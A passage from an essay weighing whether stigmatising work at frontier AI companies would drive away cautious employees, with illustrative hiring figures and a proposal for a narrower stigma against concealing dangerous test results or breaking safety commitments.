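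The most serious objection is that cautious people care most about this kind of disapproval. Suppose a company makes 100 job offers, 30 of them to people who are very worried about AI, and half of each group would normally accept. If stigma cuts acceptance to 20% among the worried but only to 45% among the rest, the company hires about 38 people instead of 50, and the worried share of hires falls from 30% to 16%. These figures are invented, but any stigma that works mainly on the conscientious will both slow the company down and leave it with less careful staff.

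As with resignations, whether that is a good trade depends on the job. Critics want slower hiring for pretraining, but losing careful recruits from the teams that test models and investigate break-ins could be disastrous. Anyone promoting the stigma would have to distinguish between these two kinds of work, which Miller doesn't do.

Stigma could also make companies more secretive. Outsiders know how worried Anthropic's staff are partly because Hubinger and Marks said so under their own names. If they had expected to lose friends and future work for it, they might have kept quiet, and their colleagues might have come to rely on one another for approval, as the scientists at Livermore did. A narrower stigma would reduce this risk. Colleagues could still respect people who work at frontier companies but refuse to work again with anyone who hid a dangerous test result, punished a colleague for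 reporting one, or knowingly trained a model past a limit the company had promised to observe.
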